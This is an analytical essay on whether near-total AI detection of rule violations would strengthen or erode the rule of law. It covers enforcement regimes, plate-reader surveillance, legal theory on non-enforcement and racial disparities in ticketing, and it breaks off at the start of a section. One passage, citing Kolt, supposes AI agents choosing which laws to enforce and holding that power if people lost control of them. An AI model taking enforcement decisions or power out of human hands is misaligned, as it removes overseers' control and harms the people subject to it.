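# Would near-total AI detection of rule violations strengthen or erode the rule of law?

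## What are near-total detection and the rule of law?

Near-total detection means that almost every rule violation is noticed and traced to a person, whether or not anyone acts on it. Suppose that a car, the phone on its dashboard and the cameras along the road record every moment its driver spends above the speed limit. On an ordinary trip to work, she drifts up to 54 km/h in a 50 zone and overtakes a lorry at 97 where the limit is 90. A patrol officer with a radar gun might catch her once in ten years, but these devices record eleven violations in a single day. The authorities could still issue eleven fines, one, or none.

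The rule of law is the ideal that those in power act through public, general and stable rules, that these rules bind officials as well as citizens, and that officials apply them through fair procedures. Societies have always pursued this ideal while the police were unaware of most violations. AI could reveal many of them, since software can check more footage and databases than any police force has the staff to check. Scholars disagree about whether this would strengthen or weaken the rule of law, partly because "enforcement" can mean several different things.

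### Four steps and four regimes

To enforce a rule against someone, an authority has to detect the violation, attribute it to a person, judge whether the conduct breaks the rule, and punish it. For the driver, detection means comparing her speed with the limit on a map. Attribution is harder than it looks, because a camera identifies the car, which her brother may have borrowed. Judging means asking whether the sensor was accurate, whether she was rushing an injured child to hospital, and whether the law excuses that. Punishing means choosing between a warning, a fine and the loss of her licence.

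AI can complete the first step while leaving the other three roughly unchanged. Taking a million speed readings instead of one requires little extra work, but each reading must still be attributed to a driver, and someone must hear the driver's side whenever one is contested. Near-total detection in the full sense covers the first step and enough of the second to attach a name to the record. It does not include judging or punishing.

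Four regimes follow, depending on how much an authority detects and what it does next.

| Regime | What the authority knows | What follows | The speeding driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial detection (today) | A small share of violations | Officials choose among the few they see | One ticket in ten years |
| Perfect enforcement | Nearly all violations | A penalty in every case, automatically | Eleven fines for Tuesday |
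| Full detection with official choice | Nearly all violations | Officials decide whom to charge, how to read the rule and how severe to be | Eleven entries in a file that an officer may or may not open |
| Technical prevention | Nothing to detect | The design of the thing rules the violation out | A car that will not exceed the limit |

The same cameras can support either perfect enforcement or full detection with official choice. The difference lies in the institutions behind them, so buying the cameras does not commit a city to either regime. A society can also use different regimes for different offenses. It could fine every parking violation automatically and still leave assault to detectives and prosecutors.

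"Perfect enforcement" has an older and looser use. Jonathan Zittrain's *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008) applied it to devices that stay connected to their makers after the sale, and described three forms. Preemption, another name for technical prevention, means designing against the conduct beforehand, as a speed bump does. Specific injunction means changing a device after someone has bought it. In 2006, for example, a Texas court ordered the satellite company EchoStar to switch off the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing units customers already had (the order was on hold during an appeal when Zittrain wrote). Surveillance means that the device reports on its user. This is only detection, which Zittrain points out can start a case rather than close it.

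Zittrain's underlying observation applies to all the regimes. He argues that law has had "flexible borders" partly because police and prosecutors have discretion, and that this flexibility shrinks when code enforces the law. He adds that where the cost of enforcement has kept a legal doctrine narrow in practice, the doctrine can reach further as the cost falls, without any legislature voting to extend it.

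Noam Kolt set out the problem in its current form in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026). Kolt argues that people, and organisations run by people, can attend to only so much, so there is "only partial detection and enforcement". AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own, could work fast enough and at a large enough scale to remove this limit, so that even the most minor infractions are discovered and penalised. Kolt thinks this would transform our relationship with law, "probably not for the better". It could end civil disobedience, and people who want to challenge a law in court might be penalised under it before the court hears them. It could also give unprecedented power to whoever controls the agents, such as companies that direct them to enforce some laws and not others for business reasons, or authoritarian governments that use them against dissent. If people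 lost control of the agents, the agents themselves would hold that power.

These dangers belong to different regimes. Civil disobedience becomes impossible, or at least ruinous, when every violation is penalized. But a company can decline to enforce a law only if someone still has a choice about enforcement, and under strictly perfect enforcement nobody does. Elsewhere in the article, Kolt describes agents that watch CCTV for traffic violations, issue citations, and eventually decide which laws to enforce and against whom. In that regime, every violation is detected, but software makes the choices about enforcement that officials would otherwise make. An argument against one regime can easily be an argument for the other, and much of the debate depends on which one a writer has in mind.

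### How far AI detection has come

The largest systems of this kind in the United States grew out of automated license-plate readers, roadside cameras that log each passing car with the place and time. The best-known supplier is Flock Safety. Kuo (2026), in *Gouging the Eyes of Big Brother*, cites the company's figure of more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies using its technology, and an NPR count of some 36 states where people have stolen, sawn down, spray-painted or shot at its cameras. Hively (2026) explains in *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* that the network now also covers pedestrians, drone footage and the "signatures" by which software can recognise a vehicle, and that police and private customers can search the results with AI.

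When searching takes little effort, more things seem worth searching for. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 log entries in which police gave loitering as the label for pulling footage of people in cars and on foot. In the past, few departments would have sent a detective to find out who had been hanging around a car park. But officers still decided to make each of these searches, which is some way short of a system that detects every loiterer automatically.

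Other programs select the targets themselves. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) collects the reporting on them. The Associated Press found in 2025 that the US Border Patrol uses AI to analyze stored plate-reader data, mark vehicles as suspicious based on their driving patterns, and flag them for stops. The American Civil Liberties Union has since published the account of a woman who was pulled over for a "suspicious" pattern during a road trip through several states, and it lists similar stops in California, Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin. According to the news site 404 Media, teams at the Department of Homeland Security single people out for stops and searches based on their "financial activity patterns".

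Another tool, ELITE, was developed by the software company Palantir for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). It combines commercial and government records into dossiers on potential deportation targets, maps where they may live, and gives each address a confidence score. In an Oregon case, a deportation officer testified that a raid under review was based on a lead from ELITE. He compared the tool to Google Maps and said he did not know what data or evidence it used to make its recommendations.

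Laperruque writes as a critic and relies on other people's reporting, but the examples are specific, and some come from court documents. The software in these cases flags legal behavior, such as an unusual route across three states or an odd pattern of payments, as a sign of possible violations that nobody has seen. American agencies in late 2026 thus collect records of much of daily life but detect actual violations in only a small part of those records. Near-total detection of something like speeding would be technically easier than what the Border Patrol is attempting, because a speed reading above the limit directly shows a violation.

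State governments have begun to limit how police use plate readers. An executive order that Missouri's governor issued in the autumn of 2026 requires officers to state a legitimate purpose for each search of plate-reader data. Agencies must also audit searches monthly and delete records within 30 days unless they belong to an active investigation. Wyoming lawmakers have considered a much stricter bill, as Lartey (2026) reports in *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech*. It would allow cameras to capture only the plate, and would give agencies three minutes to delete a record that matches no investigation or violation. Its sponsor calls it the most restrictive bill in the country, but it would still let police keep a record of every violation their cameras catch.

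### What the rule of law requires

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016, substantially revised June 2026), the basic demand of the rule of law is that people in authority exercise power within a framework of established public norms, rather than arbitrarily or on their own preferences. Philosophers dispute almost everything beyond that. Three accounts cover most of what matters for detection.

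The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out eight requirements in the 1960s. The first seven are that rules should be general, public, prospective (made before the conduct they govern), consistent, clear, reasonably stable, and possible to follow. The eighth, congruence, is that officials should act in line with the announced rules. Tasioulas explains in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* that congruence is required because the law cannot guide people if officials decide by standards other than the published ones. Fuller thought congruence was the most complex of the eight because bribery, prejudice, honest misreading, and many other things can destroy it.

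In 1977, Joseph Raz accepted a list much like Fuller's but claimed less for it. He compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which is a virtue in a knife even though a sharp knife can do harm. He thought the rule of law was one virtue of a legal system among several and should not be stretched to include democracy, human rights or justice. He valued it because governing people by predictable law treats them as beings who can plan their lives. On this view, a regime of full detection could enforce a cruel statute to the letter and still do well on the rule of law, because the statute's cruelty would be a separate fault.

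Jeremy Waldron argues that such lists are incomplete and that Fuller's eight formal principles need a matching list of procedural ones. He points to what people ask for when they invoke the rule of law. Lawyers for the detainees at Guantanamo Bay, for example, wanted hearings where their clients could confront the evidence and argue for their freedom. The procedural list in the Stanford Encyclopedia includes an impartial tribunal, a lawyer, the chance to question witnesses, and reasons that respond to what the accused has said. Waldron bases these requirements on dignity. Applying a rule to a person differs from deciding what to do about a rabid animal or a dilapidated house, because the person has her own view of what she did and whether the rule covers it.

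### What more detection could serve, and what it could strain

The obvious gain is in congruence, the match between the published rule and the one enforced. The posted speed limit is 50, but the police ignore anything under 58, and regular drivers know it. If every reading above 50 brought a fine, the two rules would match again. The law could also be applied more equally. Greenstein's *Artificial Intelligence Destroyed the Rule of Law?* uses a Council of Europe definition of the rule of law that requires laws to be "equally enforced". Zittrain grants that a traffic camera may be fairer than an officer because it gives nobody special treatment based on race, wealth or gender.

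Both gains depend on the penalty as well as the detection. In a hypothetical town with 100,000 speeding violations a month, the police notice 500 and write 400 tickets, so they knowingly let 100 drivers go. If they detect every violation but can still handle only 400 tickets, they knowingly let 99,600 drivers go. Drivers as a group pay no more in fines than before, but the gap between the rule and the practice, which came almost entirely from ignorance, now comes from choice. Congruence may therefore get worse when officials detect every violation but choose which ones to punish, depending on how they pick the 400.

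Perfect enforcement closes that gap but raises a problem of practicability. The driver can keep to 50 at any given moment, but probably not at every moment of a forty-minute drive, on hills and in traffic, five days a week. She has no complaint if Fuller's requirement is applied to each act separately, but over a year of driving the rule requires something that people do not manage. Partial detection has hidden this difference because nobody was counting violations. A legislature could restore practicability by raising the limit or adding a tolerance, if it noticed the problem.

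A large volume of cases makes it harder to give everyone a fair hearing. Zittrain's answer to false positives, flags against people who did nothing wrong, is that the accused can contest the charge in court. That works for a camera at one junction. If drivers in the invented town contest 2 per cent of their tickets, 400 tickets a month lead to 8 hearings and 100,000 lead to 2,000. The town must then hire more judges, shorten the hearings, or rely on people paying because contesting a ticket costs more than the fine.

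Secrecy does further damage, and there is real evidence of it. In the AI-prompted stops that Laperruque describes, drivers learned the true reason for the stop only through their own inquiries and court proceedings. In training slides about face recognition, the Chicago police told officers not to "let the software become exculpatory evidence". People cannot challenge evidence if the police conceal that it exists. Producing evidence of their own doesn't help either if an official may disregard it. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, says ICE officials told his side that an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the agency's face-recognition app says that the person is an alien. The app is supposed to identify people, but by his account officers may also use it to judge their status. In at least three cases reported over the past year, people spent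 months in jail after a false match.

Technical prevention, such as a car that cannot exceed the speed limit, leaves no charge to contest. Tasioulas notes that such methods, which the legal scholar Roger Brownsword calls "technological management", remove the choice whether to comply that a rule presupposes. They may be very effective. Fuller's list was written for rules, and was not meant to settle whether a society that relied on such methods would be living under law at all.

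Limits on officials are the last requirement at risk, because a record of everyone's conduct gives power to those who can search it. By August 2026 The Washington Post had found more than 50 cases in which officers used plate-reader databases without authorisation, often men tracking wives, former partners or women they wanted to meet. Lartey adds the case of an officer in San Jose, California, who looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she was. The officer was caught and lost his job but faced no criminal charge, at least in part because California's law on unauthorised searches does not cover plate-reader data. Officials could use the same access to watch political opponents. *The Law Can't Keep Up With Flock's AI Surveillance* (Matthew Cavedon and Laura Bondank-Harmon, 2026) illustrates this with an invented protester whose bumper sticker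 sets off an alert.

How much this counts against full detection with official choice depends on a long-running disagreement about official discretion. The English jurist A. V. Dicey and the economist Friedrich Hayek treated discretion as little more than arbitrary power. A reader who agrees with them should find this regime the worst of the four and see merit in perfect enforcement. Kenneth Culp Davis, an American scholar of administrative law, called such views extravagant in 1969. He argued that modern government cannot do without discretion, that discretion can secure justice in individual cases, and that the test should be whether legislation has properly authorised and structured it. By that test, the invented town may keep ticketing 400 drivers out of 100,000 if it can identify the law under which it chose them.

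## Why do legal systems leave violations unpunished?

A patrol officer in the invented town sees the driver pass at 54 km/h in a 50 zone and does not stop her. He may have a burglary to deal with. He may have seen the ambulance ahead of her and guessed, correctly, that her son is in it. His chief may have told the force to ignore anything under 58. Or he may believe that the council set the limit at 50 only because it expected the police to start writing tickets at 60.

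Legal systems let known violations go for four separate reasons: scarce resources, fairness in an individual case, a judgment that the police should leave a whole category of violations alone, and a rule that lawmakers wrote broadly because they assumed it would be enforced leniently. Cheap detection removes only the scarcity, and not quite all of it, because cameras can replace patrols but not judges or prison cells. The other three reasons would still apply even if enforcement cost nothing.

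### Scarcity and what it conceals

One undisputed reason is a shortage of resources. According to Parsh and Hessick (2025), in *The Nuances of Prosecutorial Nonenforcement*, even the fiercest academic critics of non-enforcement accept that American prosecutors cannot charge everyone against whom they have enough evidence. For a century and a half, legislatures have been adding crimes faster than anyone could fund their enforcement. This shortage forces prosecutors to drop some cases but does not settle which ones. When Marilyn Mosby, then Baltimore's chief prosecutor, stopped charging people with marijuana possession, she said that the resources would do more good against violent crime. She also cited racial disparities and the drug's small risk to public health, and only these arguments explain why she chose marijuana.

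Staff shortages can also push prosecutors towards cases that few people would put first. Parsh and Hessick cite interviews suggesting that when prosecutors lack support staff, violent and property cases suffer more than drug cases because they need victims and witnesses. AI detection could clearly help here if a video spares prosecutors the work of preparing a witness.

In 1960, the law professor Joseph Goldstein distinguished three levels of enforcement. Total enforcement would mean acting on every violation of every criminal statute. He thought a lawful state could not do this, because the limits on searches and arrests put some violations out of reach. Full enforcement is everything the police may do within those limits. Actual enforcement falls far short of that, partly because the police lack staff and partly because officers choose not to act on some violations. The officers he described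 let drug offenders go in return for information, and dropped serious assaults when the victim would not sign a complaint. Goldstein was troubled that nobody could review such choices, since a decision not to arrest, unlike an arrest, usually leaves no record. He thought the police should not have this power, and that legislatures should decide which laws to keep.

Kenneth Culp Davis, writing nine years later, regarded full enforcement as a fiction. He wanted police chiefs to admit that they enforced selectively and to publish their rules for doing so. Near-total detection would address part of Goldstein's complaint, because a record of the violation would exist even if the officer did not act on it.

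### Equity in the single case

Aristotle gave the classic account of equity in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He argued that lawmakers have to write in general terms, but on some matters no general statement is right every time. When the general wording fits a case badly, an equitable judge corrects it by deciding as the lawmaker would have done had he known of the case. Aristotle's example in the *Rhetoric* is a law against wounding with iron. A man who hits someone while wearing an iron ring breaks the letter of that law, but in Aristotle's view he has not truly committed the crime.

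Josh Bowers, an American scholar of criminal law, applied the idea to charging decisions in 2010. A prosecutor may drop a case because the evidence is weak, because the office is busy, or because the person is guilty but does not deserve a charge. Bowers calls people in the last group normatively innocent. He argues that prosecutors have the training to assess evidence and the information to manage a caseload, but no special skill in judging who deserves mercy. He says they make these judgments worst for petty offenses, where they are most needed, because they handle those cases in bulk. He suggests that lay people might make them better.

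More detection means more cases of this kind. Suppose that one speeding violation in a hundred has an excuse that any sensible person would accept but the statute does not mention. When the police in the invented town notice 500 violations a month, about five have such an excuse, and the officer at the roadside can deal with most of them by listening to the driver. When the police notice all 100,000, about a thousand have such an excuse, and no officer is at the roadside to hear it. Most of these drivers used to escape punishment only because the police did not notice them. With full detection, they would be fined unless someone deliberately excused them.

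### Whole categories

In 1930 the political scientist Schuyler Wallace published a survey that asked American district attorneys, the local chief prosecutors, whether they ever used their discretion to nullify old or unpopular laws. About 300 replied. Murray (2025), in *Prosecutorial Reform and the Myth of Individualized Enforcement*, reports that at least 90 per cent said the practice was common in their jurisdictions and that they never enforced many of the laws on the books. They most often named laws on Sunday closing, adultery and fornication, and parts of the traffic code. Many also named laws on gambling, alcohol, concealed weapons and civil rights. We know little about the prosecutors who did not reply, and Murray notes that the exact wording of the question is uncertain. But those who did reply had little reason to falsely admit in writing that they ignored statutes.

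Murray uses the survey to challenge what he calls the myth of individualized enforcement. He argues that for much of the twentieth century, prosecutors claimed to enforce every law fully. After scholars discredited that claim, a new one replaced it, that prosecutors let people off only after weighing the facts of each case. On this view, a reformer who announces that her office will stop charging a class of offenses has broken with tradition. Murray replies that conventional prosecutors have always quietly spared whole classes of offenders, including bootleggers, adulterers, lynch mobs, violent husbands and police officers.

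His history shows that categorical non-enforcement is old and common, but not that it is acceptable, since those last examples include the failure to prosecute lynching. His conclusion also depends on a wide definition, which covers any policy or practice that predictably favors leniency across a defined group of cases, even if it is unwritten or has exceptions. A critic could answer that an announced exemption lets people know they may break the statute, while an unwritten habit gives them no such assurance.

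But the announced policies are less absolute than their critics suggest. Rachael Rollins, the district attorney in Boston, listed fifteen offenses that her office would decline to prosecute or divert out of court by default, but her staff could override the default with a supervisor's approval. According to a study that Murray cites, prosecution rates for those offenses fell by only about 5 per cent on average.

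Officials on both political sides choose not to enforce some laws. Parsh and Hessick mention rural sheriffs who refuse to enforce gun laws, prosecutors in Washington, D.C., who brought almost no hate-crime cases while arrests rose, and President Trump's promise not to prosecute companies that serviced TikTok despite a federal ban. People tend to judge such decisions by what they think of the law in question.

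### Statutes that reach further than anyone intended

A legislature can write a broad prohibition knowing that officials will enforce only part of it. Scholars call this de facto delegation, in which Congress bans more than it wants punished and relies on the executive to limit enforcement. Parsh and Hessick give the example of Hillary Clinton's private email server. Her conduct appeared to fall within a statute on mishandling classified information, but James Comey, then FBI director, explained in 2016 that it did not meet the criteria the Justice Department had long used for bringing such cases. Someone who read only the statute would have misjudged which conduct the department prosecuted.

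Zittrain's point that a law can reach further as enforcement gets cheaper applies most directly to laws written more broadly than their drafters expect them to be enforced. A drafter who wants to be sure of catching a few bad actors may write a ban that also covers many harmless people, because she can count on the police never finding most of them. If the police later find every violator, officials can still leave the harmless ones unpunished, but limited detection no longer forces them to.

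### The American rule and the duty to prosecute

American courts almost never review a decision not to enforce. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the leading case on federal agencies, prisoners awaiting lethal injection had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs it had not approved for executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such refusals. The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide where its resources will do the most good, and that it generally does not use its coercive power over anyone when it declines to act. The Court also compared the agency's choice to a prosecutor's decision not to indict. A statute can rebut the presumption by giving the agency standards to follow. In a footnote, the Court left open whether judges could step in if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted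 to "an abdication of its statutory responsibilities".

*United States v. Texas* (2023) concerned federal statutes providing that immigration officers "shall" arrest certain groups of noncitizens. The Biden administration told officers to give priority to suspected terrorists, dangerous criminals and people who had recently crossed the border unlawfully, and Texas and Louisiana sued. Eight of the nine justices agreed that the two states had no standing, meaning no right to bring the suit. Justice Kavanaugh's opinion for five of them relied on the principle that nobody has a legally recognised interest in the prosecution of somebody else. He added that every administration in the roughly 27 years since Congress enacted the provisions had lacked the means to carry them out in full. He left open whether a suit could proceed if an executive wholly abandoned its duties.

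Both opinions rely partly on scarce resources. If finding violators cost almost nothing, the government would lose part of the justification that the courts have accepted. But its legal position might hardly change, because the rule on standing does not depend on budgets. An official who had the money to act and still declined would probably face no more judicial review than one who lacked the money.

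German law, by contrast, obliges prosecutors to act on every prosecutable offense for which they have sufficient factual indications, unless a statute provides otherwise, as statutes often do. An official who knowingly shields an offender can be committing a crime, and a victim can ask a court to order charges. But prosecutors may drop a lesser offense if the offender's guilt is slight and the public has no interest in pursuing it, and in many such cases the victim cannot compel a prosecution. They may also drop a charge that would add little to the penalty for another, or, usually with a court's consent, end a case in return for a payment or other condition. After charges are filed, the court has a similar power. In 2014 a Munich court used it to end the bribery trial of the Formula One executive Bernie Ecclestone, without a verdict, in return for 100 million dollars.

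Germany's legal system, the one best known for mandatory prosecution, also limits that duty to crimes. Ordinary speeding is a regulatory offense, and a separate statute leaves the prosecution of such offenses to the authority's discretion, so the duty never applied to our driver.

Article 112 of Italy's constitution obliges the public prosecutor to bring criminal proceedings, and a prosecutor who wants to drop a case has to ask a judge. But prosecutors' offices receive more cases than they can try, so they choose which to pursue first, and limitation periods have run out on many of the rest. Parliament has since acknowledged part of this. A 2015 provision exempts particularly trivial offenses from punishment, and a 2021 reform has prosecutors' offices choose their priorities within a framework that Parliament is to set.

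Countries with a duty to prosecute therefore still choose which violations to punish, Germany through published statutory exceptions and Italy through the order in which prosecutors take up cases. Near-total detection would strain these systems more than the American one, because an American prosecutor with 100,000 new cases is free to ignore them. A German prosecutor would have to bring charges in each case or find an exception that applies, and an Italian office would have a far longer queue.

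### What non-enforcement trades away

Parsh and Hessick describe the American debate as a series of trade-offs, the best known of which is between individualization and consistency. Prosecutors who decide case by case can consider every circumstance, but two shoplifters with the same record may be treated differently because different prosecutors read their files. A fixed rule against charging any theft under 200 dollars treats the two alike, but it also spares someone who has been arrested ten times. Parsh and Hessick prefer something in between, such as a list of priorities or a presumption that a prosecutor can rebut for stated reasons.

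Large-scale detection upsets that balance because considering each case takes time. If an official in the invented town spent two minutes on each of the 100,000 monthly violations, the work would require about 21 full-time staff, and two minutes is not long enough to find out about an ambulance. Near-total detection therefore leads towards fixed categories for minor offenses, regardless of who writes them.

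Neutrality can conflict with justice. Critics of broad non-enforcement want prosecutors to drop cases only for reasons unrelated to the law's merits, such as weak evidence. Parsh and Hessick doubt that such reasons stay neutral. Prosecutors used to refuse sexual assault cases if the victim had been drinking, because they thought juries would not believe her, and so based their policy on jurors' prejudices. But Parsh and Hessick are equally doubtful about telling prosecutors to "do justice", since reformers and hardliners will both say that they already do.

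There is also a trade-off in who decides whether to prosecute, because the junior prosecutor knows the case but the head of the office answers to voters. That accountability is often nominal. In one national study, only 26 per cent of chief prosecutors in the smallest offices had faced an opponent at the last election, compared with 65 per cent in the largest. Voters also cannot judge a policy they have never heard of. In a survey covering four states, more than half of the offices had a policy of less than full enforcement for marijuana possession, but only 19 per cent had announced their policy.

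The last trade-off is between transparency and public safety, because some people defend keeping enforcement policy secret. The legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen distinguished conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials how to respond. If the public hears only "do not exceed 50" and the police hear "ignore anything under 58", drivers will try to stay under 50 and those who slightly exceed it will go unpunished. If the second rule is announced, drivers will treat 58 as the limit. Parsh and Hessick think this argument assumes that people know the statute perfectly but know nothing about how officials apply it. They expect people to learn simple exemptions and miss complicated ones. A speed tolerance is a very simple exemption, so Dan-Cohen's worry is stronger for our driver than for most offenders.

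### The charge that officials rewrite the law

Many scholars think that leaving violations unpunished is wrong in principle once it goes beyond single cases. Zachary Price argues that a prosecutor who adopts a general policy of leniency replaces the statute the legislature passed with a narrower rule of her own. Robert Delahunty and John Yoo base a similar argument on the US Constitution's requirement that the president "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". Bruce Green and Rebecca Roiphe reach much the same conclusion without relying on the Constitution. They argue that a prosecutor is a kind of trustee for the whole public, and that she fails in that role if she gives up judging individual cases to carry out the program of the people who voted for her.

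Politicians have acted on this view. Georgia and Texas have passed laws against categorical refusals to prosecute. In 2022 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, suspended an elected prosecutor, Andrew Warren, whom he accused of adopting blanket non-prosecution policies.

Kerrel Murray defends consistent leniency on democratic grounds. He argues that a prosecutor who tells voters before an election which offenses will go uncharged, and wins, has a mandate from the community, much as a local jury may refuse to convict. Critics answer that voters elected the legislators too. Jonathan Adams, a district attorney in Georgia, objected to his state's new law because adultery is still a crime there and his office never charges it. If a consistent policy of leniency usurps the legislature's power, he would have to prosecute a few adulterers to avoid usurping it.

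De facto delegation is a better answer where it applies. If legislators wrote a broad statute because they expected officials to enforce it with restraint, an official who does so is doing what they wanted. But legislators seldom state that expectation, so an official can claim their silent consent for almost anything.

All sides in this dispute have appealed to the scarcity of enforcement resources. Critics excuse much non-enforcement because officials cannot punish every violation, and defenders present policy choices as budget decisions. For example, the memorandum that created DACA, the Obama administration's program for immigrants who had arrived as children, described the program as a way to save resources for more important cases. If enforcement became cheap, neither side could rely on scarcity. The critics' charge would apply to every unpunished violation, and defenders would need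 an argument for restraint that does not depend on the budget.

### A duty not to enforce everything

Thomas, in *Does the State Have an Obligation Not to Enforce the Law?* (2024), offers one. A shortage only excuses a state that fails to enforce, he observes, and is compatible with a duty to enforce as much as it can. So he sets aside shortages, along with unjust laws and biased policing, and asks whether any reason for restraint remains. He concludes that the state has a general duty not to enforce its laws maximally, by which he means at some arbitrarily high rate. The duty can give way to stronger considerations, and it exists alongside the ordinary duty to enforce. He gives six reasons for it:

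1. Maximal enforcement is inefficient. Past some point the money would do more good elsewhere, and a city without jaywalkers is no prize if its streets are falling apart.
2. It is oppressive. Thomas cites East Germany, and a Los Angeles police program that contacted some of its targets, directly or through friends and family, upwards of thirty times a week.
3. It defeats itself, because threats displace the better motives people have for obeying.
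4. It impedes moral progress, because people learn that a law is mistaken partly by seeing others break it.
5. It deepens existing inequalities, because privileged offenders are harder to catch and better able to fight a charge.
6. It belittles citizens by treating them all as people who behave only under threat.

One could reply that these are complaints about having too many laws, since people object to maximal enforcement against jaywalking but not against murder. Thomas answers with two imaginary societies. Core City has kept only the laws it cannot do without, such as those against murder, assault, rape and robbery, and enforces all of them maximally. It has no separate crime of carjacking, since the laws on theft and violence already cover it. Broad Society has a large, overlapping code, some of it superfluous, and functions because it enforces only part of it.

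He argues that the six reasons still apply to Core City, though he grants that some are weaker there. Efficiency matters less when the crime is murder, and few people refrain from murder only because the police are watching. But he thinks the war on terror showed that round-the-clock surveillance would be oppressive even if it targeted only serious criminals. The insult may even be worse, since the state would be telling people that it does not trust them to avoid murder and rape.

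Broad Society also has advantages that Core City lacks. Convicting someone of domestic violence condemns a betrayal of trust that an assault conviction leaves out, so an overlapping statute can be worth having. But if the state enforced every applicable law, each such case would also bring many lesser charges. A large code also gives officials laws they can adapt when circumstances change. Thomas cites an American law against bribing foreign officials, which has become a means of protecting human rights.

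Neither of these advantages clearly requires non-enforcement. Legal systems have rules for overlapping charges, and German courts generally impose a single sentence where one act breaks several criminal laws. As for adaptation, Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that a few general rules on harm, contract and fraud, which judges extend case by case, handle new technology better than a growing number of special statutes. If he is right, Core City could adapt too. Thomas first calls Broad Society preferable, all things considered, but later allows that a reasonable person might combine Core City's short code with Broad Society's restraint.

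### If enforcement cost almost nothing

Thomas treats high enforcement as expensive. If software could detect, prove and penalize violations for a few cents each, the argument from inefficiency would lose most of its force, because the state could no longer say that the money would be better spent on roads. Some of the argument would remain, since fines, lost licences and prison place burdens on the people punished that police budgets don't include.

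The charge that maximal enforcement belittles citizens also weakens when enforcement is nearly free. Hiring a thousand officers to catch jaywalkers would insult a city's residents, but leaving an existing camera switched on is much less insulting, just as a ticket barrier does not imply that every passenger is a fraud. Thomas also complains that maximal enforcement puts bicycle thieves on a level with serial killers, since the state spends freely on both. When enforcement is nearly free, spending no longer shows what a society cares about, but the size of the penalty can. The argument about inequality changes too, because it assumes that powerful offenders are hard to detect. Cheaper enforcement does not affect the claims about motives and moral progress, which depend on evidence about how people behave.

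Cheap sensors may be less intrusive than thirty visits a week, but they can watch many more people, and the oppression comes largely from being watched, whether or not a fine follows. A state could therefore fulfill Thomas's duty by punishing only one recorded violation in a hundred and still cause the oppression that he gives as his second reason for the duty. To avoid that, it would have to limit detection as well as enforcement.

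Thomas's case is weakest against a Core City that can enforce its laws without intrusive surveillance. He asks what purpose maximal enforcement could serve apart from enforcing the law for its own sake. For robbery and rape, it protects future victims and gives past ones some redress. If a city could solve every rape without watching everyone's bedroom, it is hard to see why it would owe anyone a duty to leave some unsolved. There is still room for equity in individual cases, but that argues more for careful judgment after detection than for a lower rate of enforcement.

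His conclusion holds up much better when the code is broad. The countries that would get cheap enforcement already have thousands of overlapping offenses, many of them drafted on the assumption that officials would hold back. The likely result is a third kind of society, with the laws of Thomas's Broad Society and the enforcement of his Core City. Equity, the sparing of whole categories and the legislature's own expectations are all reasons against that combination, however cheap enforcement becomes.

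The harder problem is how a state would carry out the duty. Thomas doubts that an official could invoke it in a particular case, and suggests building it into the design of institutions. In his account of prosecutorial discretion, the state declines to invest in maximal enforcement, and officials then choose among cases on neutral principles. Declining to invest limits enforcement only while enforcement is expensive. If software made it cheap, a legislature that wanted the same restraint would have to write it into law, as a speed tolerance, a repeal, or a limit on what cameras may record.

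## Would full detection make enforcement more equal?

Police who notice one violation in two hundred have to decide where to look. Suppose the police chief in the invented town has two radar guns and sends both to the east side, where people are poorer and complain less. Drivers on the west side speed just as often, but by the end of the month almost all of the 400 tickets have gone to drivers from the east side, and the records make it look as if the bad drivers live there. This can happen even if each officer treats every driver he meets the same way.

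If every street had detectors, the police chief would no longer make this decision. This is the strongest rule-of-law argument for near-total detection, and it has persuaded some scholars who have little trust in the police.

### Where officers look

Real police forces concentrate their attention similarly. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compared ten American cities and found that areas with 10 per cent of the residents had between 56 and 76 per cent of the speeding stops. Many of the cities had racial disparities, but the worst affected group varied. When enforcement is this concentrated, moving a few patrols can change which group gets the tickets.

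The best-known American example is Ferguson, Missouri, where an officer shot and killed Michael Brown in 2014. The Justice Department's *Investigation of the Ferguson Police Department* (2015) found that the city used its police largely to raise revenue, and that this harmed Black residents most. They made up 67 per cent of the population but 85 per cent of vehicle stops, 90 per cent of citations and 93 per cent of arrests, according to the ABA Journal's *Justice Department finds 'unconstitutional policing' in Ferguson; racial bias, revenue focus cited*.

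The gap was even wider for some offenses that depend heavily on an officer's judgment. Black people received 95 per cent of the charges for "Manner of Walking in Roadway". Grist's *In Ferguson, walking while black was a crime* quotes the investigators on "ped checks", in which officers stopped people on foot, often without any reason to suspect a crime. Officers gave four or more citations to a Black person in a single incident 73 times, and to anyone else only twice.

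A town's residents are not the same people as its drivers, so comparisons with the population are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Another of the department's findings partly avoids this problem. Route Fifty's *In Ferguson, Racial Bias Makes Police Officers Worse Than Machines* (2015) reported that Black drivers received 72 per cent of speeding citations when officers used radar or laser, but 80 per cent when they used other methods, such as judging speed by eye. Radar and laser seem to have removed some of the bias, although officers still chose which cars to point them at.

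*High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025), by Justin Holz of the University of Michigan and his co-authors, uses 19 million location readings from the phones of 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. The readings show how fast each driver was going before any officer got involved. At the same speed, police were 24 to 33 per cent more likely to cite a minority driver than a white one. Minority drivers also paid fines up to 34 per cent higher, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025). The two groups had similar rates of accidents and reoffending, which counts against the idea that officers were using race as a rough guide to dangerous driving. The sample contains only about 1,400 citations, and people who drive for a living have good reason not to speed, so the percentages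 may differ for other drivers.

### Why courts seldom step in

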